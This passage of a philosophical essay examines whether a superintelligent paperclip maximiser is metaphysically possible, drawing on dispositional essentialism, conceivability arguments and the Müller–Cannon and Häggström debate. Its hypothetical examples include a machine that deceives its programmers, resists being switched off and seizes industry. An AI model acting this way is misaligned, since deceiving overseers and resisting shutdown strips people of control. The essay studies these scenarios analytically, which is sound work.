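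Ellis and Lierse don't extend their theory to every disposition. They point out that vases, ecosystems, personalities and fabrics can all be fragile without sharing any intrinsic property. We group them together because we need to handle them with care. They contrast cheating with beta decay, in which an atomic nucleus emits an electron. Every case of beta decay is essentially the same process, whereas people can cheat in countless ways that have nothing in common except that they give an unfair advantage.

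Intelligence looks more like cheating, which can be done in many ways, than like beta decay, which has a single underlying mechanism. For example, a person and a chess program may both find a winning move by very different methods. If intelligence covers many different structures, it probably has no hidden nature that ties it to one set of goals.

Philosophers disagree about how far genuine powers extend beyond fundamental physics. In *Fundamental Powers, Evolved Powers, and Mental Powers*, Bird (2018) is sceptical of the existing arguments for higher-level powers, but makes an exception for properties that owe their existence and nature to natural selection. These may include the mental properties of organisms, so his argument might apply to human planning but not to a machine that plans equally well. In *Evolved Powers, Artefact Powers, and Dispositional Explanations*, Vetter (2018) objects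 that Bird's argument would count so many properties as powers that they would no longer form a select class. Giannotti finds no deep difference between natural dispositions and those of autopilots or predictive text, and concludes that if the natural ones are real properties, so are the artificial ones.

Suppose Giannotti is right, and a machine's ability to plan is as genuine a power as charge. We would then know that this ability is essentially an ability to plan, but not whether it comes with any particular final goal.

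### A skill that leaves its target open

Shoemaker borrows an example from Robert Boyle. A key can open your front door only because the door happens to have a certain lock. If you changed the lock, the key would lose that power without itself changing. But its power to open locks of a certain *structure* depends only on the key itself, and Shoemaker thinks that the key's shape and composition necessarily give it this power.

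A burglar's skill at picking locks is similar. It is by its nature a skill at opening certain kinds of lock, but it doesn't determine whose door the burglar will open. A locksmith who helps people locked out of their homes may have the same skill. Likewise, an agent that plans well can work out how to reach an outcome, but which outcome it tries to reach seems to depend on something else.

Shoemaker's earlier idea of a conditional power, introduced in *Causality and Properties* (1980), makes the comparison more exact. A thing has a conditional power if it would have a certain power provided it also had certain other properties. Anything shaped like a knife would be able to cut butter if it were also made of wood or steel. Similarly, a highly intelligent agent would be good at making paperclips if it wanted paperclips, and staples if it wanted staples. Shoemaker later stopped identifying properties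 with clusters of conditional powers, but he still held that properties confer their powers essentially. Even if intelligence is such a property, its essence could be a long list of these conditionals, each with a different goal.

This doesn't prove the orthogonality thesis, because a conditional can be true even if nothing could meet its condition. For example, if a knife were made of fog, it might be able to do remarkable things, but fog can't hold the shape of a knife. We would still have to know that, for every goal, an intelligent agent could want it.

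A skill may also require certain traits in the person who has it. Picking a difficult lock takes patience, whoever owns the door, so someone who can't bear to sit still may never learn. A critic of orthogonality could look for a similar requirement in planning, perhaps curiosity for its own sake. But finding one would take evidence about how planning works, which the general theory of dispositions doesn't supply.

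### Humean replies and restricted recombination

Humeans can accept much of what essentialists say about charge by treating it as a point about words. *Laws, necessities and properties* mentions the view that "charge" is partly defined by its theoretical role. On this view, we call something charge only if it makes like repel like, so "like charges repel" is necessary by definition, as "uncles have nieces or nephews" is. If this is right, Hume's dictum survives, because the property itself could exist in a world where it did something else, though we wouldn't call it charge there.

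Another reply is that dispositions don't always produce their usual effects. A poison need not kill someone who has taken the antidote. Dispositionalists used such cases against Humean definitions of dispositions, and Schrenk (2010), in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, argues that they also trouble essentialists who equate having a disposition with a metaphysical necessity. An essentialist can answer that only the tendency is necessary, and that other things may interfere with the result. But this makes the view a weaker objection to orthogonality. Even if intelligence had an essential tendency to produce kindness, some other feature of a mind might block it every time, so the tendency might not be enough to justify optimism about superintelligence.

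Those who believe in essential powers can also keep a restricted form of recombination. Shoemaker allows that a property can occur with different properties "insofar as this is compatible with the laws". Ellis and Lierse hold that spatial relations are not themselves dispositions, so their view gives us no general reason to stop rearranging things in space. This suggests a principle along the following lines:

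- Restricted recombination: for any possible things, and any arrangement of them that the laws allow, some world contains duplicates of those things in that arrangement, and what happens next is whatever their powers produce.

This principle allows fewer worlds than Lewis's. A severed head could sit on a table, but it couldn't talk unless something supplied it with air. The electrons could start a millimetre apart, but they couldn't stay there without something to hold them in place.

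In one respect, though, the restricted principle is more useful to a defender of orthogonality. The planner in the stationery factory has a separate predictor, utility function and search procedure. If we use Lewis's principle to put duplicates of these parts together, the laws in the resulting world might be so different that the machine does nothing. But if the parts have their powers intrinsically and essentially, their duplicates will work there as they do here, and a planner whose utility function counts staples will make staples. The defender still has to describe a machine whose parts fit together, which is much harder for a superintelligent planner.

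### Which versions of the thesis change

Dispositional essentialism doesn't affect the claim in Bostrom's footnote, which is only about *logical* possibility. Essentialists can agree that "electrons that attract each other" contains no contradiction and still deny that such electrons could exist.

The thesis changes most if we read it as a claim about metaphysical possibility, because its defenders can no longer appeal to Hume's dictum or to minds in worlds with other laws. If someone showed that our laws prevent a highly intelligent agent from wanting paperclips, defenders couldn't reply that such an agent could exist under different physics, unless perhaps it were made of alien ingredients. A single design that obeys our laws would still show that the combination is possible. Most of the dispute would then be about nomological possibility.

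Essentialism makes no difference to the nomological version, which any argument about danger needs, or to the strong thesis that wanting paperclips need not make an agent less efficient. Suppose that goal halved a machine's efficiency under our laws. If those laws are necessary, it might do so in every world with our kind of matter, but we would still have to discover the loss by studying machines and minds.

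## Conceiving a superintelligent paperclip maximiser

Someone who rejects Hume's dictum might still be impressed by the paperclip maximiser itself. Most people who hear it described feel that they understand what such a machine would be, and notice nothing contradictory in the description. This suggests a short argument:

1. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser is conceivable.
2. Whatever is conceivable is possible.
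3. So a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible.

Philosophers have used arguments of this form for centuries. Mizrahi and Morrow, in *Does Conceivability Entail Metaphysical Possibility?*, discuss a famous recent example, David Chalmers's argument that zombies, creatures physically identical to us but without consciousness, are conceivable and therefore metaphysically possible. The paperclip argument is also about metaphysical rather than physical possibility. We can easily conceive of a faster-than-light spaceship, but that doesn't show that the laws of nature allow one.

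The argument works only if "conceivable" means the same thing in both premises. In an undemanding sense, the maximiser is obviously conceivable, but it is doubtful that everything conceivable in that sense is possible. A more demanding sense makes the link with possibility more plausible, but makes it harder to tell whether the maximiser is conceivable.

### Negative and positive, prima facie and ideal

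Sepetyi (2017), in *The Conceivability-to-Possibility Entailment*, sets out the distinctions Chalmers uses to make the term precise. A claim is negatively conceivable if we can't rule it out by reasoning alone. It is positively conceivable if we can imagine, in some detail, a situation in which it is true. Either kind can be prima facie, meaning that the claim passes the test on first reflection, or ideal, meaning that it would still pass after reflection that no better reasoning could overturn. (Chalmers also separates primary from secondary conceivability, to deal with cases like water and H2O.)

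| | Prima facie | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | We look for a contradiction and don't find one | Perfect reasoning wouldn't find one either |
| Positive | We imagine a situation that seems coherent and seems to make the claim true | We could fill in every detail, and the claim would still be true in that situation |

Goldbach's conjecture shows how much these differences matter. It holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two prime numbers, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Nobody has proved it or found an exception. Mathematicians have thought hard about the conjecture and its negation without finding a contradiction in either, so both are prima facie negatively conceivable. But mathematical truths are necessary, so whichever of the two is false is impossible, although we can't tell which one that is.

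So failing to find a contradiction doesn't guarantee possibility. Chalmers replies that the conjecture was never a very compelling counterexample, because philosophers who argue from conceivability nearly always mean positive conceivability. We might picture a mathematician announcing an exception to the conjecture while her colleagues applaud. But she could be mistaken, so we have pictured evidence that the conjecture is false, not a situation in which it is false.

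Positive conceivability can also mislead. In a puzzle due to José Benardete, there are infinitely many grim reapers. Reaper 1 will kill you instantly at 1 p.m. if you are still alive, reaper 2 will do so at 12.30, reaper 3 at 12.15, and so on, with each interval after noon half the previous one. You are alive at noon, and nothing except a reaper can kill you. Each reaper is easy to picture, and it seems we could put them all in one scene. But you can't be alive at any moment after noon, because infinitely many reapers would already have had the chance to kill you. None of them can have killed you either. Reaper 5, for instance, could kill you only if you had survived reaper 6, who would have killed you if you were alive.

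Nothing is wrong with any single reaper, and we find the contradiction only by working through the times. A few minutes' thought is enough here, but some contradictions are harder to find. The logician Gottlob Frege assumed, in effect, that for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. He had good reasons for this assumption, and it survived a great deal of reflection until Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Such a set would be a member of itself if and only if it weren't.

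Chalmers thinks that cases like Frege's, in which someone reflects carefully and still misses a contradiction, are extremely rare. He therefore regards positive conceivability on good reflection as an excellent but imperfect guide to possibility. Sepetyi objects that we can't know how rare these cases are, because we know only about the contradictions that someone has found.

The paperclip maximiser is at least prima facie negatively conceivable. To strengthen the argument, a defender needs to show that we can positively conceive of it, and that what we imagine would remain coherent as we filled in the details.

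### A label, a behaviour or a working design

People who imagine a superintelligent paperclip maximiser may have in mind only a label, such as "a machine that is brilliant at everything and wants nothing but paperclips". Understanding the words and how they fit together doesn't show that such a machine is possible, since we also understand "the largest prime number", and there is no such number.

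More often, people imagine a behaviour. They might picture a machine that outwits its programmers, takes over the steel industry and covers a continent with factories. This is more vivid than a label, but the same scenes would fit several other descriptions:

- The machine wants to carry out its owner's last instruction, and would have made thumbtacks if he had asked for them.
- It wants a signal that happens to arrive whenever a sensor counts another paperclip.
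- It wants paperclips and also wants to understand physics for its own sake, but it studies physics out of sight.
- It is following a plan that somebody else worked out, and it isn't intelligent at all.

To imagine a paperclip maximiser rather than one of these, we would need to imagine what goes on inside it. We did this on a small scale with the planner in the stationery factory. We could follow every step of its choice between two plans, so we had good reason to think such a machine was possible.

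We can't do the same for a superintelligence. Its predictor would have to anticipate how governments, rival engineers and suspicious programmers would respond to plans that nobody has tried. When we try to imagine this predictor, we tend to picture a box labelled "predicts extremely well". We have then labelled a part of the machine instead of the whole, but we still haven't described how it works. We could picture the same box even if predicting well on this scale required something that conflicts with a pure interest in paperclips.

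We know that human beings are possible because they exist, even though nobody can fully imagine how a human brain works. So their example doesn't show that demanding a working design for the maximiser is unfair. A defender who had such a design could also argue from the design itself, and it would no longer matter much whether anyone found the machine easy to imagine.

### Yablo's test and transparent iron

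In 1993 the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed, as *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* summarises it, that we are justified in judging something possible if we can imagine a world that we take to verify it. The claim must be true in the imagined world, not merely believed there. If we imagine a reliable witness accusing the butler, for example, we haven't yet imagined a world in which the butler is guilty.

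Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri explain in *Moderate Modal Skepticism* how Peter van Inwagen used this test to argue that we know much less about possibility than philosophers suppose. He accepts that we know many everyday possibilities, such as that a table could have been two feet to the left, or that John F. Kennedy could have died of natural causes. But he denies that we can know whether more remote things are possible, such as a thick sheet of solid iron that is transparent to visible light.

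Van Inwagen says that to imagine transparent iron, we would have to imagine the metal's structure in the kind of detail that physicists need to explain superconductivity. It isn't enough to picture a scientist accepting the Nobel Prize for discovering transparent iron and holding up something that looks like a lump of glass. He agrees that we have then imagined a world, but says we haven't settled whether it contains transparent iron, because the lump could be glass and the scientist could be a fraud.

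His argument has two premises. The first is that, testimony aside, we can know that something untrue is possible only by imagining a sufficiently detailed situation in which it is true. The second is that we can't imagine enough detail in remote cases. Iron is opaque because of how its electrons respond to light. The story about the Nobel Prize contains no detail about electrons, so it doesn't show whether they could let light through while the material remained iron.

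The usual stories about the paperclip maximiser leave similar gaps. They describe the speeches it makes to deceive people and the factories it builds, but not how it forms new concepts, decides what to investigate, or keeps the same goal as its understanding of the world changes. If intelligence conflicted with a pure paperclip goal, the conflict would presumably arise in these processes, just as any obstacle to transparent iron would come from its electrons.

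### Does van Inwagen's argument prove too much?

*Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* objects that van Inwagen's argument applies equally to everyday claims. When we imagine the table two feet to the left, we don't imagine its molecules or the grain of the floor. If missing detail defeats the claim about iron, it seems to defeat the claim about the table too, and we would know hardly anything about what is possible. To avoid this result, the paper defends a version of Yablo's test. *Van Inwagen's modal skepticism* instead develops Yablo's account further to defend van Inwagen's argument.

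Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri instead criticise the argument for assuming that something is possible if and only if it is true in some possible world, and therefore that we must imagine a whole world to know that it is possible. They think it is far from obvious that there are any possible worlds, even if we don't think of them as Lewis did. They also consider Timothy Williamson's approach, on which we learn what is possible by working out what would happen if something were the case. They find no good argument there for van Inwagen's full scepticism, but they find support for a weaker thesis that still justifies his warning about how philosophers use claims of possibility.

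The table also differs from the iron for a simple reason. We have seen many tables in many places, and we know that moving one two feet doesn't change what it is made of, so we can leave out the molecules when we imagine the move. We have no such experience of making iron transparent while keeping it iron.

The paperclip maximiser seems to fall somewhere between the two. We already have machines that pursue narrow goals, and some of them plan well within a limited field. A chess program can find a winning move without loving chess or caring about justice. This makes the maximiser more credible than transparent iron, for which there is no comparable starting point. But imagining a far more intelligent machine doesn't tell us whether what is true of existing machines would also be true of it.

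### What the imaginer stipulates

A picture can also seem to show more than it does because we have added something to it. Kung (2002), in *Imagination and Modal Epistemology*, distinguishes, roughly, between what a mental image itself presents (the basic content) and what we stipulate about it (the assigned content).

One of his examples is a fistfight between Mark Twain and Sam Clemens. We can picture two men with moustaches hitting each other, and decide that one is Twain and the other is Clemens. But "Mark Twain" was Clemens's pen name, so the fight is impossible. The image shows only that two men could fight. We assign the identities ourselves, and we can do so only if we don't know, or choose to ignore, that Twain and Clemens were the same man.

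Kung accepts that we really do imagine the impossible in such cases, whereas on other theories we only *think* we do. He concludes that imagination can be evidence of possibility, but not when we assign the crucial part of what we imagine in a way that could simply reflect our ignorance.

When we imagine a paperclip maximiser, we assign both its intelligence and its final goal. We can picture a row of metal cabinets, a screen covered in diagrams and a mountain of paperclips. This image presents neither trait, since we could keep the image the same and stipulate that the machine is stupid but lucky, or that its final goal is to please its builder. Even if no possible machine combined superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips, we could form the same image and attach the same description to it.

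A defender could object that this would make it impossible to learn anything about minds by imagining them. Suppose your neighbour is making coffee, and you imagine her wanting tea instead. Her desire isn't visible in the image either, so you have to assign it, yet you judge correctly that she might have wanted tea.

The objection has some force, but your judgement about your neighbour doesn't depend on the image, because you know many people who want tea and are otherwise much like her. On Kung's distinction, we can know that what we assign to an image is possible, provided we have some other reason to think so. We need to find such a reason for the paperclip maximiser.

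### A genius who rejects evolution

In 2023, the blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog compared the paperclip maximiser to a being that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which it believes to be false. We can imagine such a being, and there are even some very clever creationists. But we wouldn't expect a superintelligence to reject evolution, because a mind that reasons well in general would also reason well about where species come from. Likewise, he argues, being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser doesn't show whether a mind that intelligent would see that some things aren't worth doing.

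This imaginary genius would understand how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, how mutations spread through a population, how to date a fossil from the surrounding rock, and how to breed dogs. Each detail we add makes its ignorance of evolution stranger, and we have to invent more excuses for why it doesn't draw the obvious conclusion. The being seemed easy to imagine at first only because we hadn't thought about how much else it would know.

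The parallel is less damaging to the claim that a paperclip maximiser is possible. A being that kept its views on evolution separate from the rest of its knowledge might be very odd, but it isn't clearly impossible. Even if it were impossible, a paperclip maximiser might not be. Evidence can correct a good reasoner who is wrong about evolution, just as it can correct one who is wrong about the colour of the sky. But it could correct a paperclip maximiser's goal only if some facts can both show that a goal is mistaken and move an agent who grasps them to abandon it. Bentham's Bulldog believes there are such facts, but he isn't certain, and his confidence in the orthogonality thesis is close to 50 per cent.

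In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson observes that a paperclip maximiser is supposed to understand human moral philosophy better than any human, so that it can deceive people, yet never use what it has learned to question its own goal. He writes, "I acknowledge that this is possible. I deny that it's trivial."

He compares the machine to real people with an IQ of 180 who have mastered science and literature but mostly care about heroin. He thinks that intelligence and goals are normally that unrelated only after somebody has made an effort to separate them. He therefore rejects what he calls the practically relevant version of the orthogonality thesis and accepts at most a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", on which intelligence and goals may be largely but not completely independent.

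Aaronson's remark counts against treating it as obvious that such a machine is possible, though not against the possibility itself. If we can imagine the machine mastering moral philosophy only by not thinking about what this would involve, we haven't imagined much. A defender can return to the machine that knows what people consider right and wrong but has no moral opinions of its own. This seems coherent and is easier to picture than a genius who breeds dogs and rejects evolution. But it still assumes that a machine could understand moral arguments that well without being moved by them.

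### Conceiving of the opposite

If conceivability is a good guide to possibility, both sides should be able to use it. A critic might say that intelligence is necessarily linked to some goals. Perhaps no agent could understand suffering well enough to predict everything that sufferers do without coming to care about it. This may well be false, but it doesn't seem contradictory, so it is conceivable in the same undemanding sense as the paperclip maximiser.

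Let *P* be the claim that there is a superintelligent agent whose only final goal is to make paperclips. On the critic's view, *P* is necessarily false, or □¬*P*. If everything conceivable is possible, we can then argue as follows:

1. *P* is conceivable, so ◇*P*.
2. □¬*P* is also conceivable, so ◇□¬*P*.
3. If ◇□¬*P*, then □¬*P*.
4. But □¬*P* contradicts ◇*P*.

The third step uses S5, the system of logic that most philosophers accept for metaphysical possibility. In S5, what is possible doesn't vary between worlds, so if *P* is impossible at one possible world, it is impossible at all of them. *P* and □¬*P* therefore can't both be possible, and at least one of them only seems conceivable.

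The natural response is that the two aren't equally conceivable. We can try to picture one machine that makes paperclips, but to picture □¬*P* being true we would have to survey every possible world and see that none contains such a machine. Mizrahi and Morrow compare imagination, on this view, to a telescope that can show us one world but can't zoom out to show us all of them. A critic might imagine a hundred superintelligences that each come to care about suffering, but this wouldn't show that every possible superintelligence must.

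This gives the defender some advantage, because a single example would establish ◇*P*, whereas no number of examples would establish □¬*P*. But the advantage depends on whether we can properly imagine that example, and so far we have only named it and imagined its behaviour.

### Mizrahi and Morrow's two arguments

Mizrahi and Morrow use the modal logic S5 to argue that the principle linking conceivability to possibility is self-refuting. They target Chalmers's careful version, which says that whatever is ideally and positively conceivable, in the primary sense, is possible.

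Mizrahi and Morrow first ask us to imagine intelligent beings whose judgements about possibility are systematically distorted, much as a stroke can cause a specific problem with vision. Even after ideal reflection, these beings judge certain impossible things to be possible. If we can conceive of them, we can conceive of Chalmers's principle being false, so by that same principle it could be false. In S5, whatever is possible is necessarily possible, so it is necessary that the principle could be false. Mizrahi and Morrow infer that, contrary to the principle, conceivability isn't conclusive evidence of possibility.

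Their other argument involves a perfect deity, loosely inspired by Spinoza, who controls every event and whose attributes and actions are all necessary. In a world with such a deity, nothing could have happened otherwise, however easily we can conceive of alternatives. If the deity is possible, it is possible that Chalmers's principle is necessarily false, and in S5 it follows that the principle is false. If it isn't, something that seems perfectly conceivable is impossible.

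Neither argument is decisive. A defender of the principle can say that the distorted beings aren't reflecting ideally, because better reasoning would correct them. Mizrahi and Morrow answer that if "conceivable" comes to mean only "correctly judged possible", the principle becomes true by definition. A defender can also say that the deity only seems conceivable, since it conflicts with the apparent possibility of things happening otherwise. That may be right, but it shows how easily we can be wrong about what is ideally conceivable.

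They also criticise the more modest view that conceivability is some evidence of possibility. They argue that anyone who holds this view must accept that there are brute metaphysical laws, which rule out some things that involve no contradiction. We have no way to discover these laws, and for all we know they rule out most of what we can conceive.

This criticism applies to people who think that *ideal* conceivability is fallible. We can hold the more modest view that ordinary conceivability is fallible without believing in brute laws, because ordinary people often miss contradictions. Somebody who conceives of an exception to Goldbach's conjecture may be conceiving of something impossible without noticing, simply because mathematics is hard. Conceiving of something can therefore be weak evidence that it is possible, and how weak depends on how likely we were to notice a problem.

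### The charge of circularity

A defender might rely on ideal conceivability, since it has the closest link to possibility. Sepetyi replies that this makes the argument circular. As far as he can tell, ideal reflection is just reflection that is never wrong about what is possible. On that reading, the claim that whatever is ideally conceivable is possible means only that whatever is possible is possible.

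Chalmers denied this when Sepetyi wrote to him. He answered that a claim is ideally negatively conceivable if it can't be known a priori to be false, and that this definition doesn't mention possibility. Sepetyi wonders whether this avoids the problem, because he defines "logically possible" in the same way. He also follows Chalmers in identifying metaphysical possibility with logical possibility. Someone who distinguishes the two can reject the charge of circularity, but then needs an argument from logical to metaphysical possibility.

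Sepetyi's better point is about how we could ever know that something is ideally conceivable. Chalmers says that even imperfect reasoners can know some cases, for example that 0 = 1 is not ideally conceivable. Sepetyi agrees, but says we know this only because we already know that 0 can't equal 1, so thinking about an ideal reasoner adds nothing. There is a similar difficulty if ideal reflection means reflection that nobody could overturn, because we can know only that nobody has overturned it so far.

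Likewise, to know that the paperclip maximiser is ideally conceivable, we would have to know that perfect reasoning would find no conflict between superintelligence and the goal of making paperclips. But the conceivability argument was supposed to settle whether there is a conflict. The argument from the size of the space of possible minds also had to assume that there was none.

Sepetyi doesn't conclude that we should stop trying to conceive of things. When we fill in a description, we may notice a contradiction we had missed, and if we don't, we have some reason to think the description is coherent.

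### No contradiction has been shown

Defenders of orthogonality often say that critics have the burden of proof. Nobody has found a contradiction in the idea of a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, and it seems reasonable to treat something as possible until somebody shows that it isn't. Stuart Armstrong lists what people who deny the thesis would have to establish.

This is a fair reply to a critic who claims that the maximiser is *impossible*. It is less effective against someone who only doubts that it is possible, because that person hasn't made a claim that needs proof. Similarly, a mathematician who takes no position on whether Goldbach's conjecture is true doesn't need to provide a counterexample.

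How much we learn from not finding a conflict depends on how likely we were to find one. Let *q* be the probability, before we start looking, that there is a general conflict between high intelligence and the paperclip goal. Let *d* be the probability that our search would have found the conflict if it existed. If we search and find nothing, the probability of a conflict falls to

*q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*)

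Suppose that *q* is 30 per cent, the figure used earlier for someone who takes such a conflict seriously.

| Chance of finding a conflict if there were one (*d*) | Probability of a conflict after finding none |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% |

If the conflict lay in the meanings of the words, as it does for a married bachelor, *d* would be close to 1, because many people have thought about paperclip maximisers and somebody would almost certainly have noticed it by now. We can therefore be confident that the maximiser is conceptually possible, which is roughly what Bostrom claims in his footnote about logical possibility. However, a very deep contradiction, like the one Russell found, might have escaped everyone.

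The chance of finding a conflict if there is one, *d*, is much lower if the conflict depends on how intelligence works, because we would have to imagine the workings to notice it, and most people imagine only the behaviour. If *d* is 10 per cent, someone who began with a 30 per cent suspicion of a conflict and found none should lower it only to about 28 per cent. If only experiments could reveal the conflict, as only experiments could reveal that water can't stay liquid in an open pan at 200 °C, then *d* is zero and conceiving of the maximiser gives us no evidence that it is metaphysically possible.

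## Could the link be a necessity that only investigation reveals?

Chemists had to discover that water contains hydrogen, because nobody could have worked it out just by thinking. Yet water could not have lacked hydrogen, according to an argument that the American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made famous in the 1970s. Philosophers use the term "a posteriori necessity" for a truth that could not have been otherwise but that we can know only by investigation.

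A critic of orthogonality might suspect that a similar truth connects intelligence with certain motives. If so, we could imagine a superintelligent paperclip maximiser as easily as we can imagine water without hydrogen, but that wouldn't show that one is possible.

### Water and its lookalike

Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes exactly like water and quenches thirst as well, but has a different chemical composition, which he abbreviated to XYZ. He thought this liquid would not be water, just as fool's gold is not gold. We use "water" for the stuff in our own rivers, whatever that turns out to be, and it turned out to be H₂O.

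Kripke made a similar point about names. Ancient astronomers called a bright object in the evening sky Hesperus and one in the morning sky Phosphorus. Both were the planet Venus. People could learn this only by observation, but Venus could not have been a different planet from itself.

Water without hydrogen seems conceivable because we can imagine rivers full of a watery liquid with another composition. What we imagine is coherent, and our only mistake is to call the liquid water.

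Chalmers makes this more exact by distinguishing two ways of considering an imagined world. We can consider it as actual, by supposing that our own world is like that. If chemists found that our rivers had always contained XYZ, we would conclude that water is XYZ. We can also consider it as counterfactual, by holding fixed what water really is and asking what would have been true if the rivers had contained XYZ. They would then have contained something other than water.

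| Claim | XYZ world considered as actual | XYZ world considered as counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| "Water is XYZ" | True | False |
| "The liquid in the rivers is XYZ" | True | True |

A claim is *primarily* conceivable if we can conceive that it is actually true, and *secondarily* conceivable if we can conceive that it might have been true, given how things actually are. "Water is XYZ" is conceivable only in the primary sense. Chalmers concludes that such cases don't break the link between conceivability and possibility, because there is a possible world with XYZ in its rivers, and we just have to describe it carefully.

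### If "intelligence" worked like "water"

Suppose "intelligence" names whatever underlies the competence of the minds we know, all of them human or animal. Suppose also that neuroscientists discover that this includes certain motives, such as curiosity and concern for companions. Intelligence without those motives would then be impossible, just as water without hydrogen is. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes a related claim about evolved minds, that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish.

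We could still imagine a machine that plans brilliantly and whose only goal is to make paperclips. Its ability, which we might call schmintelligence, would resemble intelligence the way XYZ resembles water. But a man who can't swim can drown in XYZ just as he can in water. Similarly, a schmintelligent machine could predict our plans and outwit us just as well as an intelligent one.

The same point can be put in symbols. Let *Kx* mean that *x* has the inner structure that underlies competence in known minds, *Cx* that *x* has the competence itself, and *Mx* that *x* has the motives. The imagined discovery is

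□∀*x*(*Kx* → *Mx*)

This is compatible with

◇∃*x*(*Cx* ∧ ¬*Mx*)

because something might have the competence without the structure. The second formula describes the machines that people worry about.

"Intelligence" in Bostrom's sense, unlike "water", names a functional kind, so whether something is intelligent depends on what it can do. Intelligent things, like cases of cheating, can therefore have many different inner structures.

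A functional term applies to anything that plays the relevant role, whether we consider a world as actual or as counterfactual. So if the paperclip maximiser is ideally conceivable, no discovery about brains could show that we had merely misdescribed it.

People can define "intelligence" differently. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that the ability to determine which goals are worth pursuing could count as a form of intelligence. *Architectural Wisdom* calls the questioning of goals "wisdom" and keeps "intelligence" for optimising within a goal. But the choice of word doesn't change what a machine can do, as with Arbital's example of a machine that can enclose a star.

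### A limit on the competence itself

To show that we are safe, a critic needs a necessity about the competence, whatever produces it. If *Gx* means that *x* has the final goal of making paperclips, the claim would be

□∀*x*(*Cx* → ¬*Gx*)

Functional kinds can have limits of this sort. A heat engine is anything that turns heat into work by letting heat flow from a hot place to a cold one. If the hot place is at 500 kelvin and the cold one at 300, no heat engine can turn more than 40 per cent (1 − 300/500) of the heat it absorbs into work. The limit is the same whether the engine uses steam, air or a substance nobody has tried. The definition of a heat engine doesn't mention this limit, and physicists had to discover the laws it follows from.

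A critic could hope for a similar result about planning, perhaps that anything able to plan well enough to outwit humanity must care about something besides paperclips. The result wouldn't have to hold in every possible world, because the danger depends only on what the actual laws of nature allow.

### Necessities that no reasoning could detect

Alternatively, a critic might claim that competence excludes the paperclip goal in every possible world, although no contradiction or law of nature explains why. Chalmers calls a claim a "strong necessity" if it is true in every possible world even though we can coherently conceive, even after ideal reflection, that it is actually false. In Kripke's examples, we conceive of a possible world but misdescribe it, whereas with a strong necessity there would be no possible world for us to misdescribe.

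Some theists believe in a strong necessity: they hold that God exists in every possible world, but that reasoning alone can't rule out a world without God. Some materialists similarly accept that zombies are coherently conceivable but deny that they are possible. On the strictest view of the laws of nature, no possible world has different laws, which would make the laws strong necessities too. Chalmers replies that all these views are highly controversial, so none gives us a clear example, and that Kripke's cases don't support them.

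He also argues that we have no use for strong necessities. We use possible worlds to make sense of how people think and reason. For example, a physicist comparing two theories of gravity works out what would follow from each. To describe her reasoning, we need worlds in which each theory is true, even if someone insists that one of those worlds is metaphysically impossible. So we need all the coherently conceivable worlds anyway. Together with ordinary facts, such as that water is H₂O, and the rules for describing worlds as actual or as counterfactual, they also account for Kripke's examples, so a second, narrower kind of possibility would explain nothing more.

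This argument from economy may not persuade a theist who has independent reasons to think that God exists necessarily. But it is hard to see what independent reason anyone could have to believe in a brute connection between competence and kindness, since one between competence and cruelty would be no less likely. Even if engineers tried for centuries to build a brilliant paperclip maximiser and always failed, a law of nature could explain their failure as well as a brute necessary connection could.

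### Reflecting on goals

A link between intelligence and goals is more credible if somebody can explain how it works. Müller and Cannon suggest that it works through reflection. They object that the argument for existential risk relies on general intelligence in one premise and instrumental intelligence in the other, so they ask whether using one notion throughout would repair the argument.

Suppose first that both premises are about general intelligence. Humans can reflect on their goals and revise them for ethical reasons. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that as a waste of a life. An intellect that greatly exceeds ours should also be able to revise its goals this way, so Müller and Cannon think orthogonality would need substantial new arguments.

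Suppose that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, poses no threat because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, a successor would have to take the wider world into account and infer, for example, that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

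But they ask why the machine, if it can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, couldn't also realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than Go. They find it arbitrary to allow the first thought and not the others. They conclude that no single notion of intelligence makes both premises true, though they accept that instrumental AI could still do great damage.

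Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider all these thoughts without accepting them. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence makes it less likely to believe this, because the claim is false. The machine can also consider whether killing all humans would be bad, other things being equal. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the answer is no, since the number of wins is held equal.

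He also doesn't think that reflection would usually change a paperclip maximiser's goal, because the maximiser would judge the change by what it wants now, like Gandhi with the pill. One exception is when a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser changes its goal, and promises to make a huge number of them if it does.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow outlook and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a true paperclip maximiser. It would have had a more complicated goal, such as making paperclips until it found something worthier.

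He later admits that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of the simple kind, which is part of what he is defending. Defenders of orthogonality can evidently also make their view true by definition, by refusing to call anything a final goal if reasoning could change it.

Müller and Cannon also consider whether defenders could say that no goal is really better than any other, so reflection has nothing to discover. They object that defenders would then have to state this assumption and argue for it. But a defender can avoid the assumption by accepting that some goals are better and denying that a machine must care which ones are.

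### Would moral knowledge motivate a machine?

Some moral realists think that "good", like "water", names a natural property whose nature we have to discover by investigating the world. We discovered that water is H₂O, and we might similarly discover that goodness is, perhaps, whatever enables people to flourish. A superintelligence might be extremely good at this investigation, but learning what goodness is might not make it want people to flourish. The discovery would establish a necessary connection between goodness and flourishing, not between *knowing* what is good and wanting it.

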